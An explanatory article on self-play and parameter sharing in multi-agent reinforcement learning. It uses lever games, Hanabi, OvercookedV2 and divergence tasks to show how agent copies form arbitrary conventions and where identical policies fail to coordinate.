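# Self-play and parameter-shared agents as evidence on coordination among copies of one AI model

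## What are self-play and parameter sharing, and in what sense are the agents copies?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents learning by trial and error in one environment. Researchers often let one learning program play every part in a game (self-play) or run a whole team from one neural network (parameter sharing), rather than building each agent separately. The resulting agents are often copies of one another, and they have to act well together. Their behaviour bears on whether copies of an AI system can coordinate simply because they are built alike. This question has become practical now that companies run many instances of one language model at once.

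### Policies and cooperative tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to a probability for each available action. In current work, a neural network usually computes the policy, and the numbers that training adjusts are the network's weights.

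*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model of cooperative tasks, in which several agents share one reward. Each agent chooses its actions based on what it has seen, and the agents' actions jointly change the environment. In the card game Hanabi, a common test in the field, players see their partners' cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited number of hints and on what they can infer from each other's moves. A perfect game scores 25 points.

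Some light notation helps later. Write h₁ for everything agent 1 has observed and done so far, a₁ for its next action, and π₁(a₁ | h₁) for the probability that its policy gives to that action. For two agents the probability of a pair of actions is a product:

π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂)

Because the probabilities multiply, neither agent's choice can depend on what the other is choosing at that moment, or on anything that only the other has seen. Any coordination comes from the two policies already being compatible, helped by what each agent can observe of the other's earlier moves. The pair's expected total reward is J(π₁, π₂).

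### Self-play

In self-play, the same learner controls an agent and its partners or opponents during training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that controls both players and improves both strategies over many rounds.

In the simplest version, a single network that starts with random weights plays both sides of a game. It chooses each player's action using only that player's observations. The program records the actions and rewards from both players' points of view and uses both records to update the one set of weights, so the same updated network plays both sides of the next game. After training, the weights stop changing and each agent runs separately, with access only to its own observations.

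The term also has a looser sense. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish "policy self-play", where a policy trains directly against itself, from "algorithm self-play", where the agents need only use the same learning algorithm. Policy self-play needs roles that are symmetrical, or that the programmer can make so. In chess, a program can rotate the board by 180 degrees and swap the colours of the pieces, so that a policy that has only played White can choose moves for Black. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess this way from 44 million games against itself. This method doesn't work for a football team's attackers and defenders, because their roles call for different actions, but algorithm self-play can train a separate network for each role.

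Agents trained by self-play do not necessarily have identical weights. Two networks with different weights can be trained together as one joint policy, each adapting to the other's behavior over many games. Some methods also train the current policy against its own past versions, which have different weights.

### Parameter sharing

Parameter sharing means running several agents from one set of network weights and updating those weights with the experience of all of them. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work from 1993 and its use with deep networks to 2017. It is now the usual choice for teams of similar agents, and Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, call it the "default substrate" of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement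 learning. It is attractive because the number of weights stays the same however many agents there are, and every agent's experience helps train all the others.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) place 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around. At each step every agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In this game each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent's input is five binary digits, which record what its four neighbours and the agent itself did in the previous round. One network, shared by all the agents, has a single hidden layer of 96 units and uses these digits to estimate the values of cooperating and defecting. The agent then picks between the two with some randomness. All 900 agents act at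 the same time, and each receives the average payoff of its own four games. The network learns from random batches drawn from a common store of every agent's experience. After 95,000 steps, Weng and Lee switch learning off and measure behaviour for another 5,000.

Five binary digits allow only 32 different inputs. With 900 agents on the grid, at least 29 must have the same input at any moment, and the network gives those agents exactly the same probabilities. Agents get different probabilities only because their neighbourhoods differ. They share weights, but each collects its own payoff rather than a common reward, so parameter sharing by itself does not make a task cooperative.

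Agents with identical action probabilities can still act differently. If a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for some input, two agents that draw independently from it will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the two actions are equally likely, the agents will match half the time. In practice, agents that share a network also behave differently because, as Amato notes, they have observed different things, and programmers sometimes label each agent's input so that the network can tell the agents apart.

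Self-play refers to who an agent trains with and parameter sharing to how many sets of weights there are, but the two can overlap. Terry and colleagues point out that in a competitive game, parameter sharing with such labels is the same method as simple self-play. Running instances are copies if they use the same trained weights, each with its own inputs. The 900 agents on the grid are copies in this sense. Weng and Lee also ran a variant in which they split the agents at random into ten groups with one network each, so each agent had copies only within its group.

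### Self-play scores and cross-play scores

Agents that have trained together can look highly skilled and still depend on one another's habits. To detect this, researchers repeat the training in independent runs, which use the same algorithm on the same task and usually differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. The self-play score is the reward agents earn with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score is the reward they earn with partners from another run or, more broadly, from another method or developer.

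Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the procedure for two players. Each trains a complete pair of agents, keeps one and discards the other, and the two agents left over then play together. Their illustration is a pair of robots that must avoid a collision. Say the robots approach each other head-on and earn 1 point if they pass safely and 0 if they crash. They pass if both swerve to their own right, and equally if both swerve to their own left. Now suppose run A produces agents A₁ and A₂, which always swerve right, and run B produces B₁ and B₂, which always swerve left. The scores are:

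- self-play: J(A₁, A₂) = 1 and J(B₁, B₂) = 1
- cross-play: J(A₁, B₂) = 0 and J(B₁, A₂) = 0

Each run has found a perfect solution, but the mixed pairs crash every time, which the designers could not have predicted from the self-play scores. If run B had also settled on the right, every score would be 1. If separate runs settle on left and right equally often, a mixed pair will crash half the time on average, which is the figure Treutlein and colleagues give.

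The gap can be just as wide in a complex task. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi models with one of the strongest methods then available. The models averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. They differed in architecture as well as in seed, which may explain some of the gap.

### What "same policy" can mean

People often say that two agents have the same policy, and the phrase can refer to several facts that do not always go together.

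The agents may have the same weights, in which case they produce the same probabilities for any given input. They may have the same inputs when they choose, meaning the same observations or, for a language model, the same text. Or they may have the same training history, meaning that they learned from the same experience.

Agents with equal weights behave the same way only when they receive the same inputs. Agents can also share a training history without having equal weights. For example, the two halves of a jointly trained policy may be different networks that learned from the same games. Albrecht and colleagues also describe "experience sharing", in which each agent keeps its own network but learns from data that all the agents collected, and the networks may end up with different policies.

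| Pair of agents | Same weights | Same inputs | Same training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with shared parameters | Yes | Only when their observations happen to coincide | Yes, and it includes acting together |
| Two agents from independent runs | No | Only when their observations happen to coincide | No; same algorithm and task, separate experience |
| Two chat sessions of one language model | Yes, if the provider runs the same version for both | Only if the entire text matches, including any hidden instructions | Yes, but usually without practice at acting together |

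The last column needs a qualification for chat sessions. Amato reports that experimenters testing language models on cooperative games have paired a finished model with a copy of itself without training the two as a team. Other researchers train teams of language models on a joint reward, treating the prompt as the observation and the whole reply as the action. Whether two copies have learned to work together therefore depends on the particular system and cannot be inferred from their having the same weights.

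"Copy" can also have a stricter meaning than the one used here. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) count language-model agents as exact copies only if they share the same base model, quantization (the numerical precision of the weights), surrounding software and prompt. They think exact copies rarely meet in practice. Two customers' assistants may well run on the same model without being exact copies, because each customer has written different instructions.

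### Shared dispositions and reasoning about a copy

Copies might coordinate for two different reasons. One is shared dispositions. The same weights, or weights adjusted to each other in training, may lead them to compatible actions without either needing to consider who its partner is. The other is explicit reasoning about the partner as a copy, such as "whatever I decide here, it will decide too, so I should pick the option that is best if we both pick it".

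Kundu and colleagues studied explicit reasoning of this sort by having nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt did not mention how similar the other player was, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. When the prompt included a similarity score from 0 to 100%, six of the nine moved from full defection at 0% to full cooperation at 100%. An automated review of their written reasoning found more "we will choose alike" arguments as the score rose. One of the remaining models, GPT 5.4 mini, defected at every level. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom its choice could not affect, which is the position of causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory, by contrast, lets an agent treat its choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do.

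The agents on Weng and Lee's grid cannot reason in either way, because none of their five binary digits indicates that the neighbours run on the same network. Hanabi agents are more complicated because they take in a long history and respond to what a partner's hint implies. But training has fitted those responses to one particular partner, and afterwards the policy gives the same probabilities for the same history, whoever the partner is. An agent that relied on the thought "my partner is a copy of me" would have to act differently on learning that the partner was a stranger, and an ordinary self-play agent has no step that makes this adjustment.

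This makes these agents useful as evidence about copies. The two explanations are hard to separate in a language model, because two copies may reason their way to the same answer as a result of a shared disposition to reason that way. Self-play agents show what shared dispositions achieve without any such reasoning. Researchers can also retrain them from a new seed, give them separate weights or swap their partners, and observe what changes. Researchers need separate tests to learn how far the results apply to copies of a language model, mainly because those copies have usually not been trained as a team.

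## How does training together produce an arbitrary convention?

Nothing in the task favored right or left when the two robots met head-on, yet each training run settled on one side. A game with two levers is simple enough to show in a few lines of algebra how this kind of choice arises in training.

### Two equal levers

Two agents each pull lever A or lever B at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. One shared policy controls both agents and picks lever A with probability p. Their expected score is the chance that both pull A plus the chance that both pull B:

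J(p) = p² + (1 − p)²

The score is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and it is lowest, at 0.5, when p = 0.5. If p = 0.5 + d, where d is the policy's lean towards A, the score is 0.5 + 2d², so a lean in either direction improves it. The slope of the score is 4d, so the push away from p = 0.5 gets stronger as the lean grows.

Suppose each training update changes p by 0.05 times the slope. The new lean is then d + 0.05 × 4d = 1.2d. A policy that starts at p = 0.51 reaches 0.56 after ten updates, 0.88 after twenty and 1 after twenty-two, at which point both agents always pull A. A policy that starts at 0.49 moves just as fast in the other direction, and its agents end up always pulling B. At exactly 0.5 the slope is zero, so the policy could in principle stay there, but even the smallest disturbance would start moving it towards A or B.

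An agent's expected reward for pulling A is the chance that its partner pulls A. At p = 0.51, the expected reward is 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, so training makes A more likely. This raises the expected reward for A, and the next update makes A even more likely.

Real training programs adjust a network's weights rather than p itself, and they estimate the slope from a limited number of sampled games. This changes the speed of the process and adds noise. The initial lean comes from this noise and from the random starting weights, so together they determine which lever the agents will pull, even though they are unrelated to the levers themselves.

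Agents with separate networks reach a convention in much the same way. If their leans towards A are d and e, their score is 0.5 + 2de, and the slope for each agent is twice the other's lean. Each agent therefore moves towards whatever its partner already favours. If one starts with a lean of 0.03 towards A, the other starts with a lean of 0.01 towards B, and both use the same step size, the second will lean towards A within four updates, and both will end up pulling A. Training together produces the agreement here, and sharing weights only makes it quicker.

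An entropy bonus can make the balance at 0.5 stable. Programmers often add this reward for keeping choices random so that agents go on trying alternatives. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same final policy from every starting point. The proof covers any task of the standard cooperative kind, for policies stored as a table of probabilities. In the two-lever game, the bonus needs a weight above 0.5 to have this effect. The agents then stay at p = 0.5, which avoids an arbitrary choice of lever but means they match only half the time.

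### Ten levers, one of them worth less

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers. Two agents who pull the same lever earn 1.0 point if it is one of nine ordinary levers and 0.9 if it is the tenth. They earn nothing if they pull different levers.

If the policy starts by picking each lever with probability 0.1, the average reward is 0.1 for pulling an ordinary lever and 0.09 for pulling the tenth, so training favors the ordinary levers from the first update. The ordinary levers differ only by small random amounts at first, but the policy comes to pick one of them more and more often, just as it did with lever A. Across 30 runs, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents learned to get the full reward of 1.0 with their training partners.

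The agents learn to pull one of the nine ordinary levers because those give a higher reward, but which of the nine they settle on is a matter of chance. The nine are interchangeable, so each has a one-in-nine chance of becoming the convention. A method that maximises the team's own score should never choose the 0.9 lever. However, it is the only lever that two agents that had not trained together could both single out, so a training method called other-play selects it.

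Training could still settle on the tenth lever, which is worth 0.9. If a policy happened to start with a strong lean towards that lever, pulling it would already earn a higher reward than pulling any other. Once both agents always pull it, they lose the whole reward if only one of them switches. Training together therefore doesn't guarantee the best convention or any particular one, though in a game this small it usually finds one of the best.

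In a three-action game from Forkel and colleagues, both agents get 2 points if they both take the first action or both take the second, and they lose 2 if one takes the first and the other the second. If either takes the third action, both get 1 point. The third action needs no convention, but a pair that trains together can do better by settling on the first or second. The researchers trained five pairs at each of six weights of the entropy bonus. The pairs stopped favouring the first or second action only when the weight passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

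### Codes for signalling

Agents also need conventions to communicate. Suppose a sender sees one of n equally likely meanings and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the meaning, and both earn 1 point if the guess is right. A perfect code gives each meaning its own signal. There are n! perfect codes, because the first meaning can take any of n signals, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. All of them earn the same score.

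A code can start by chance, as the choice of lever did. At first, the sender's signals and the receiver's guesses are nearly random. If the sender happens to use signal 3 slightly more often for meaning 2 than for other meanings, the receiver gains by guessing meaning 2 when it sees signal 3. The sender then gains by using signal 3 for meaning 2 even more often.

With five meanings there are 5! = 120 perfect codes. Now take a sender who uses one of these codes and a receiver who uses another, both drawn at random. The receiver guesses a given meaning correctly only if both codes assign it the same signal, which has a probability of 1/5. Over five meanings, the codes agree on 5 × 1/5 = 1 meaning on average. The same sum gives one meaning for any n. Counting all the possibilities for n = 5 gives:

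| Meanings on which two random codes agree | Number of codes out of 120 | Share of guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 0% |
| 1 | 45 | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 40% |
| 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% |

Two agents cannot agree on exactly four of the five meanings, because only one signal would be left for the fifth. The receiver's average score is 20%, the same as blind guessing, so even though each agent's code is flawless, on average it doesn't help a partner that learned a different one at random. With ten meanings, the number of possible codes rises to 3,628,800 and the average score falls to 10%.

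Training can also fail to produce a full code. If the sender's signals carry no information, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to make them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Exploration makes it harder to leave. Agents in training take random actions to discover better ones, and the receiver can't tell a random signal from a deliberate one. If a sender with five signals picks one at random half the time, a receiver who knows the code perfectly will be right only 60% of the time.

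Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in a small card game. Each of two players holds a card that the other can't see, and the second player sees the first player's action before choosing. The players can earn 8 points without communicating if both always take their second action. They can earn 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. Ordinary learners averaged about 9.5 over 100 runs. Hu and Foerster then let each agent see, during training, the action its partner would have taken without random exploration. The average rose to 9.97, so the random actions had caused most of the shortfall.

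### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi requires players to invent signals as they play. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which sets out the rules. Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Each player holds five cards, or four in games with four or five players, facing outward so that only the others can see them. Together they build one stack for each colour, from 1 to 5, and every card on a stack is worth a point.

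On each turn a player does one of the following:

- Give a hint. The player chooses a partner and a colour or rank, and points out all of that partner's cards that match, for example "your first and third cards are red". At least one card must match. A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card. The team gets back one token, and the player draws a new card.
- Play a card. If it is the next card in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Either way, the player draws a replacement.

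Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team has lost three lives, or when someone has drawn the last card and every player has had one more turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but some researchers count the points it had already scored.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so a hint has to convey more than its literal content.

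Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two levels of meaning. The hint "Your third card is red" has a grounded meaning, which is true even if the player giving it picks hints at random. It may also have a conventional meaning, which depends on when a particular group of players chooses to give it.

### Conventions that Hanabi agents learned

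Foerster and colleagues trained a two-player agent called BAD, which averaged 24.2 points when games that ended with all three lives lost were scored by the cards played up to then. When one BAD player hints red or yellow, the other plays its newest card on the next turn more than 80% of the time, whether or not that card is red or yellow. Players usually know least about their newest card, so the convention lets them play it right away after a single hint. After a white or blue hint, the partner discards its newest card more than a quarter of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that players get roughly 40% of their information about their own cards from conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

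David Wu, who wrote a strong rule-based Hanabi program, studied some of BAD's games and found further conventions, which Foerster and colleagues include as anecdotal evidence. A green hint that doesn't touch the newest card appears to mean that this card is too valuable to discard. The players protect valuable cards so reliably that if a partner gives no warning, the newest card is probably safe to discard. Wu found most of the conventions understandable, although nothing in training required them to be. He pointed out that a bot's conventions could have changed with the turn number and been very hard for people to follow.

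The choice of red and yellow is arbitrary in the same way as the choice of lever. Hu and colleagues note that exchanging the colours throughout leaves Hanabi unchanged. BAD's players would therefore score exactly as well if they swapped the roles of red and blue everywhere. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, as in the five-signal game, and any of ten pairs of colours could mean "play your newest card".

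The signal's meaning is less arbitrary than the choice of colours. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours to mean "play your newest card", which suggests that the game rewards such a signal. The agreement among these agents may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the training method let agents copy weights from more successful ones.

Unlike most self-play agents, BAD explicitly calculates what a partner's action implies about the hidden cards, using the policy that both players are known to follow. This limited form of reasoning about the partner lets the players decode signals more accurately, but training still determines what the signals mean, and red hints could as easily have meant something else.

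Bard and colleagues found that conventions varied between runs of ACHA, a more standard agent that shares parameters across players and gives each player a label. In one of two runs with similar scores, a hint of any colour tended to mean that the partner could discard its fourth card. The partner did so after around 40% of colour hints, compared with about 10% of actions in general. In the other run, the colour of the hint indicated which card the partner should play. Some runs never found a good set of conventions. Of 50 two-player runs with the same settings, roughly a third scored below 15 points and no longer seemed to be improving.

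Separate runs do not always differ this much. Bard and colleagues also trained Rainbow, a simpler agent that remembers only the last action, and its runs converged on similar strategies. The players mostly hinted ranks, typically to show that the newest card was playable, and attached no special meaning to particular colours. Ranks are not interchangeable in Hanabi, because the 1s must be played first, so a convention based on rank does not have 120 equivalents. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons for the similarity. The short memory leaves fewer possible strategies, and early failures may push all of the network's reward estimates towards zero, so that every run effectively starts from the same point. Both explanations fit the lever games, where outcomes vary because several options are equally good and runs start with different leanings.

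Conventions can also be arbitrary in ways that don't depend on swapping colours. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes a training method that prevented conventions such as "yellow means your fifth card is playable". Agents trained this way still sometimes learned that any colour hint meant "play your fifth card". Swapping colours doesn't change that rule, but it is still arbitrary because the agents could have used colour hints for something else.

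People often arrive at Hanabi conventions by reasoning about why a partner gave a hint. Bard and colleagues point out that beginners start signalling playable cards in their first game, and their partners ask why they were given that hint. Written guides for experienced players often justify conventions with the same kind of reasoning. ACHA and Rainbow instead learned which responses to a hint had led to points.

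### Signalling with ingredients in OvercookedV2

An agent's conventions can be difficult to read in Hanabi because the game is complicated. They are easier to see in the simulated kitchen of *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which adapts an earlier research version of the video game Overcooked. Agents move around a grid, carry ingredients to a pot, plate the cooked dish and deliver it. All agents receive the same reward.

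In the earlier version, both agents could see everything. Gessler and colleagues limited each agent's view to a set distance and added multiple recipes, each made of three ingredients. The program picks a recipe at random and displays it on a block that agents can see only from nearby. It may pick a new recipe after each delivery and can deduct points for the wrong dish.

In one group of kitchens, only one agent can see the recipe and the other does the cooking. The agent who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the cook, but each press deducts points. It can also signal without losing points, by how it moves or by putting something on a counter in the cook's view. In recordings, the self-play agents used conventions such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Any cook could learn the recipe from the button, but the rules give an ingredient on a counter no fixed meaning,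 so the cook knows what to make from it only because the two agents have learned to use it that way.

Some kitchens from the earlier version leave little room for conventions. In a small one called Cramped Room, ten separately trained pairs all averaged close to 260 points, and agents scored almost as well with partners from other pairs. Gessler and colleagues infer that only a few strategies score highly there. The agents behave alike because the task leads all of them to the same solution.

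### What makes a convention arbitrary and what makes it stable

A convention is arbitrary if another would have paid as much. In many cases a symmetry of the task shows this directly. Write φ for a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, such as swapping two levers or two colours. If both agents apply it to their policies, their score stays the same:

J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂)

A convention is stable if an agent that departs from it alone loses reward. For any such departure π₁′:

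J(π₁′, π₂) < J(π₁, π₂)

In the two-lever game, the pair scores 1 if both agents switch from A to B and 0 if only one does. In the five-signal game, the score falls from 1 to 0.6 if the sender swaps two signals and the receiver does not.

Sharing weights does not remove this barrier, even though both agents then change together. To get from always pulling A to always pulling B by small steps, the shared policy must pass through p = 0.5, where it scores half as much. Every small step away from A lowers the score, so training reverses that step.

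Hanabi conventions are also stable because they depend on one another. If a red hint means "play your newest card", players need another way to draw attention to an older red card, and Wu thought he could see such substitutes in BAD's games. An agent that changed the meaning of red would disrupt these other signals too. Bard and colleagues define a convention as the parts of a policy that fit together like this. They add that the word is a convenient way to describe learned behaviour, as the networks contain no explicit list of conventions.

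Some arbitrary habits are not conventions. Gessler and colleagues describe a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to name the animal. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always identify the animal from the bulb, so it doesn't matter which button Alice presses.

| Behaviour | Would another choice have paid as much? | Does departing from it alone cost reward? |
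|---|---|---|
| Both agents pull lever A of two equal levers | Yes | Yes |
| A red hint means "play your newest card" | Yes, with another colour | Yes |
| Both agents pull the 0.9 lever | No, a 1.0 lever pays more | Yes |
| Players start each Hanabi stack with a 1 | No | Yes, with any partner |
| Alice always presses the same button | Yes | No, if Bob reads the bulbs correctly |

The task requires starting a stack with a 1, so competent agents from any run will do it, even if they have never trained with anyone. When copies of a model act alike, they may be following a shared convention, or each may have found the only good answer. In the second case, agents with no common origin would have agreed too.

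### Why two-player zero-sum games are different

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Separate self-play runs can settle on different policies in these games too, but the difference does no harm if the policies are optimal. Treutlein and colleagues cite a 1951 result by John Nash that optimal policies in these games are interchangeable.

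The proof is short. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected winnings when the first player uses policy x and the second uses y. The first player wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low. Suppose one run ends at an equilibrium (x, y), where neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and another ends at an equilibrium (x′, y′). Then:

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

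The first step holds because the first player can't gain by leaving (x, y), and the second because the second player can't gain by leaving (x′, y′). The remaining two steps repeat the argument with the equilibria exchanged. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. A player from one run who meets a player from the other therefore gets the same result as in either run.

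In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players can throw rock with either hand, one training run might produce players who always use the left hand for rock, and another might produce players who always use the right. If both sets choose rock, paper and scissors equally often, any pairing will break even on average.

The argument fails for the levers because both agents want the same thing. Let x and y mean "pull A" and x′ and y′ mean "pull B". The first step holds, since matching on A scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. The second step fails because it requires a mismatch to score at least as much as matching on B, and a mismatch scores less. A competitor would want to keep the first player's score at 0, but a partner would then score 0 too.

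Treutlein and colleagues note that this result holds only if the opponent also plays optimally. Two optimal poker policies may win different amounts from a weak player, and self-play often does not reach an optimal policy. The result also does not extend to games with more than two players. Even so, it explains how self-play could produce superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker no matter which of several equally good policies a run found. Those successes are therefore poor evidence that self-play agents will coordinate with a partner from another run.

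## What can identical agents not do when the task requires them to act differently?

Sharing a policy helped agents agree faster in the lever games, where both had to pull the same lever, but many tasks require agents to act differently. If two robots meet at a narrow doorway, one has to wait while the other goes through, and a search team wastes time if everyone searches the same room. Tasks that reward agents for choosing different options are divergence tasks. They are hard for copies because agents running the same policy on identical inputs have identical action probabilities, so they can act differently only by chance. To do better, they need symmetry breaking, which here means some way of giving identical agents different roles.

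### The XOR game

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses a very small divergence task called the XOR ("exclusive or") game. Two agents each choose action A or B at the same time. They earn 1 point if their actions differ and nothing if they match.

Suppose both agents run one policy that picks A with probability p. Their expected score is the chance that the first picks A and the second B, plus the chance of the reverse:

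J(p) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A deterministic shared policy, with p at 0 or 1, scores 0. The best shared policy is a coin flip, p = 0.5, which scores 0.5. Two agents with different policies could score 1 if one always picked A and the other always picked B.

If p = 0.5 + d, the score is 0.5 − 2d². In the two-lever game it was 0.5 + 2d², so training made a small d grow. Here, with the same step size, each update multiplies d by 0.8, and the policy settles at a coin flip. Further training cannot help because no shared policy scores above 0.5.

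Agents with separate weights can learn to act differently. If their leans towards A are d and e, the score is 0.5 − 2de, and each agent moves away from the action its partner favours. If one starts with a lean of 0.03 towards A and the other with 0.01, the second will lean towards B within four updates, and the agents will end up choosing different actions. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can learn an optimal solution to this game. The agents need some initial difference, because two networks that started with exactly the same lean and received exact updates would stay alike forever. In practice, random starting weights and noise in training prevent this.

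### Larger teams

The game extends to n agents with n actions, where the team scores 1 point only if every agent picks a different action. If the shared policy gives the actions probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of success is n! × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This product is largest when all the probabilities equal 1/n, so the best expected score with a shared policy is n!/nⁿ.

| Agents and actions | Possible combinations | Combinations that score | Best score for a shared policy |
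|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 0.038 |

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with only two actions in which the best score a shared policy can get also shrinks quickly as the team grows. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 point if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. The best shared policy chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and scores 2/2ⁿ on average, which is 0.5 for two agents, where the game is the same as XOR, and about 0.002 for ten.

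Part of this loss comes from requiring particular agents to be on the same side. If any five-five split counted, ten agents choosing sides at random would succeed about a quarter of the time (252 in 1,024). Identical agents are therefore much worse at filling roles assigned to particular individuals than at getting the right number of agents into each role.

Kuba and colleagues also tested weight sharing on two tasks in which several agents control different parts of one simulated robot. Their training method normally gives each agent its own weights. When the agents shared weights, they settled on worse policies, and performance fell more with six agents than with two. Sharing also broke an assumption behind the method's guarantee of steady improvement, so the lack of distinct roles may not explain the whole drop.

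### Why retraining one copy does not help

When agents share a policy that is stuck at a coin flip, retraining just one of them cannot raise the score, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. In their example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Together the taxis earn 2 points if they take different groups and 1 if both go for the same group. The best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. As long as one taxi tosses a coin, the average stays at 1.5 whatever the other does.

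Emmons and colleagues prove a general theorem about teams of interchangeable agents that all receive the same payoff. If no small change to the agents' shared policy, made to every agent at once, can raise the payoff, then the policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise the payoff by changing its own policy alone, even by a lot.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the payoff by switching to some action, and let all n agents shift a small probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one agent's action changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to ε². If ε is small enough, nearly all the changes involve a single agent, and those raise the payoff on average. This small change would therefore improve the shared policy, which contradicts the assumption that no small change could.

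The taxis can still do better than the coin toss if both change their policies in different ways. If one goes to the home group slightly more often, the other does better by always going to work, and the first then does better by always going home. Emmons and colleagues therefore call the coin toss unstable. They prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared policy is stable against small joint changes only if it is deterministic. When they generated games with random payoffs for two to five players, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the size of the game. In games where the payoff was highest when everyone chose the same action, it was always stable.

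Instability is useful in training because it lets agents with separate weights learn different behaviours. It could cause problems among deployed copies if their owners modify them separately, since the original balance depends on every copy randomising in the same way.

Identical agents sometimes lose little by being unable to divide up a task. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 point if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If each robot picked b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, they would get the right split only 39% of the time. The best shared policy is for all of them to choose a. This policy is stable, and the robots miss only the small bonus.

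### Labels

The simplest remedy is to tell each agent which one it is. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include an index in each agent's observation. In the XOR game, a single policy can then follow the rule "pick A if your index is 1 and B if it is 2", which scores 1.

Terry and colleagues prove that labels remove the limit in general. Let πᵢ be the policy that agent i ought to follow. Without labels, two agents may have the same observation ω but need different actions, and a single policy can't provide both. Labels turn these observations into (ω, 1) and (ω, 2), which are different inputs. One policy can then reproduce every agent's own policy:

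π(a | ω, i) = πᵢ(a | ω)

This shows that a suitable shared policy exists. Training may not find it, though it does in simple cases. Fu and colleagues built a small grid world in which two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge and must swap places, but only one can cross at a time. The best possible score is −0.48. Labelled agents and agents with separate weights both reached it, while unlabelled agents with shared weights averaged −0.64. Labels also raised the win rate on nine of ten maps in a StarCraft combat test, in one case from 35% to 89%.

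Labels work less well when agents need many different behaviours. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) tested ten agents that each had to reach a landmark of their own colour but could not see that colour. A shared network that received each agent's label had all the information it needed, but its performance dropped sharply with only three colours. Using a larger network for more colours did not solve the problem, so Christianos and colleagues suspect that agents disrupt one another's learning when they update the same weights.

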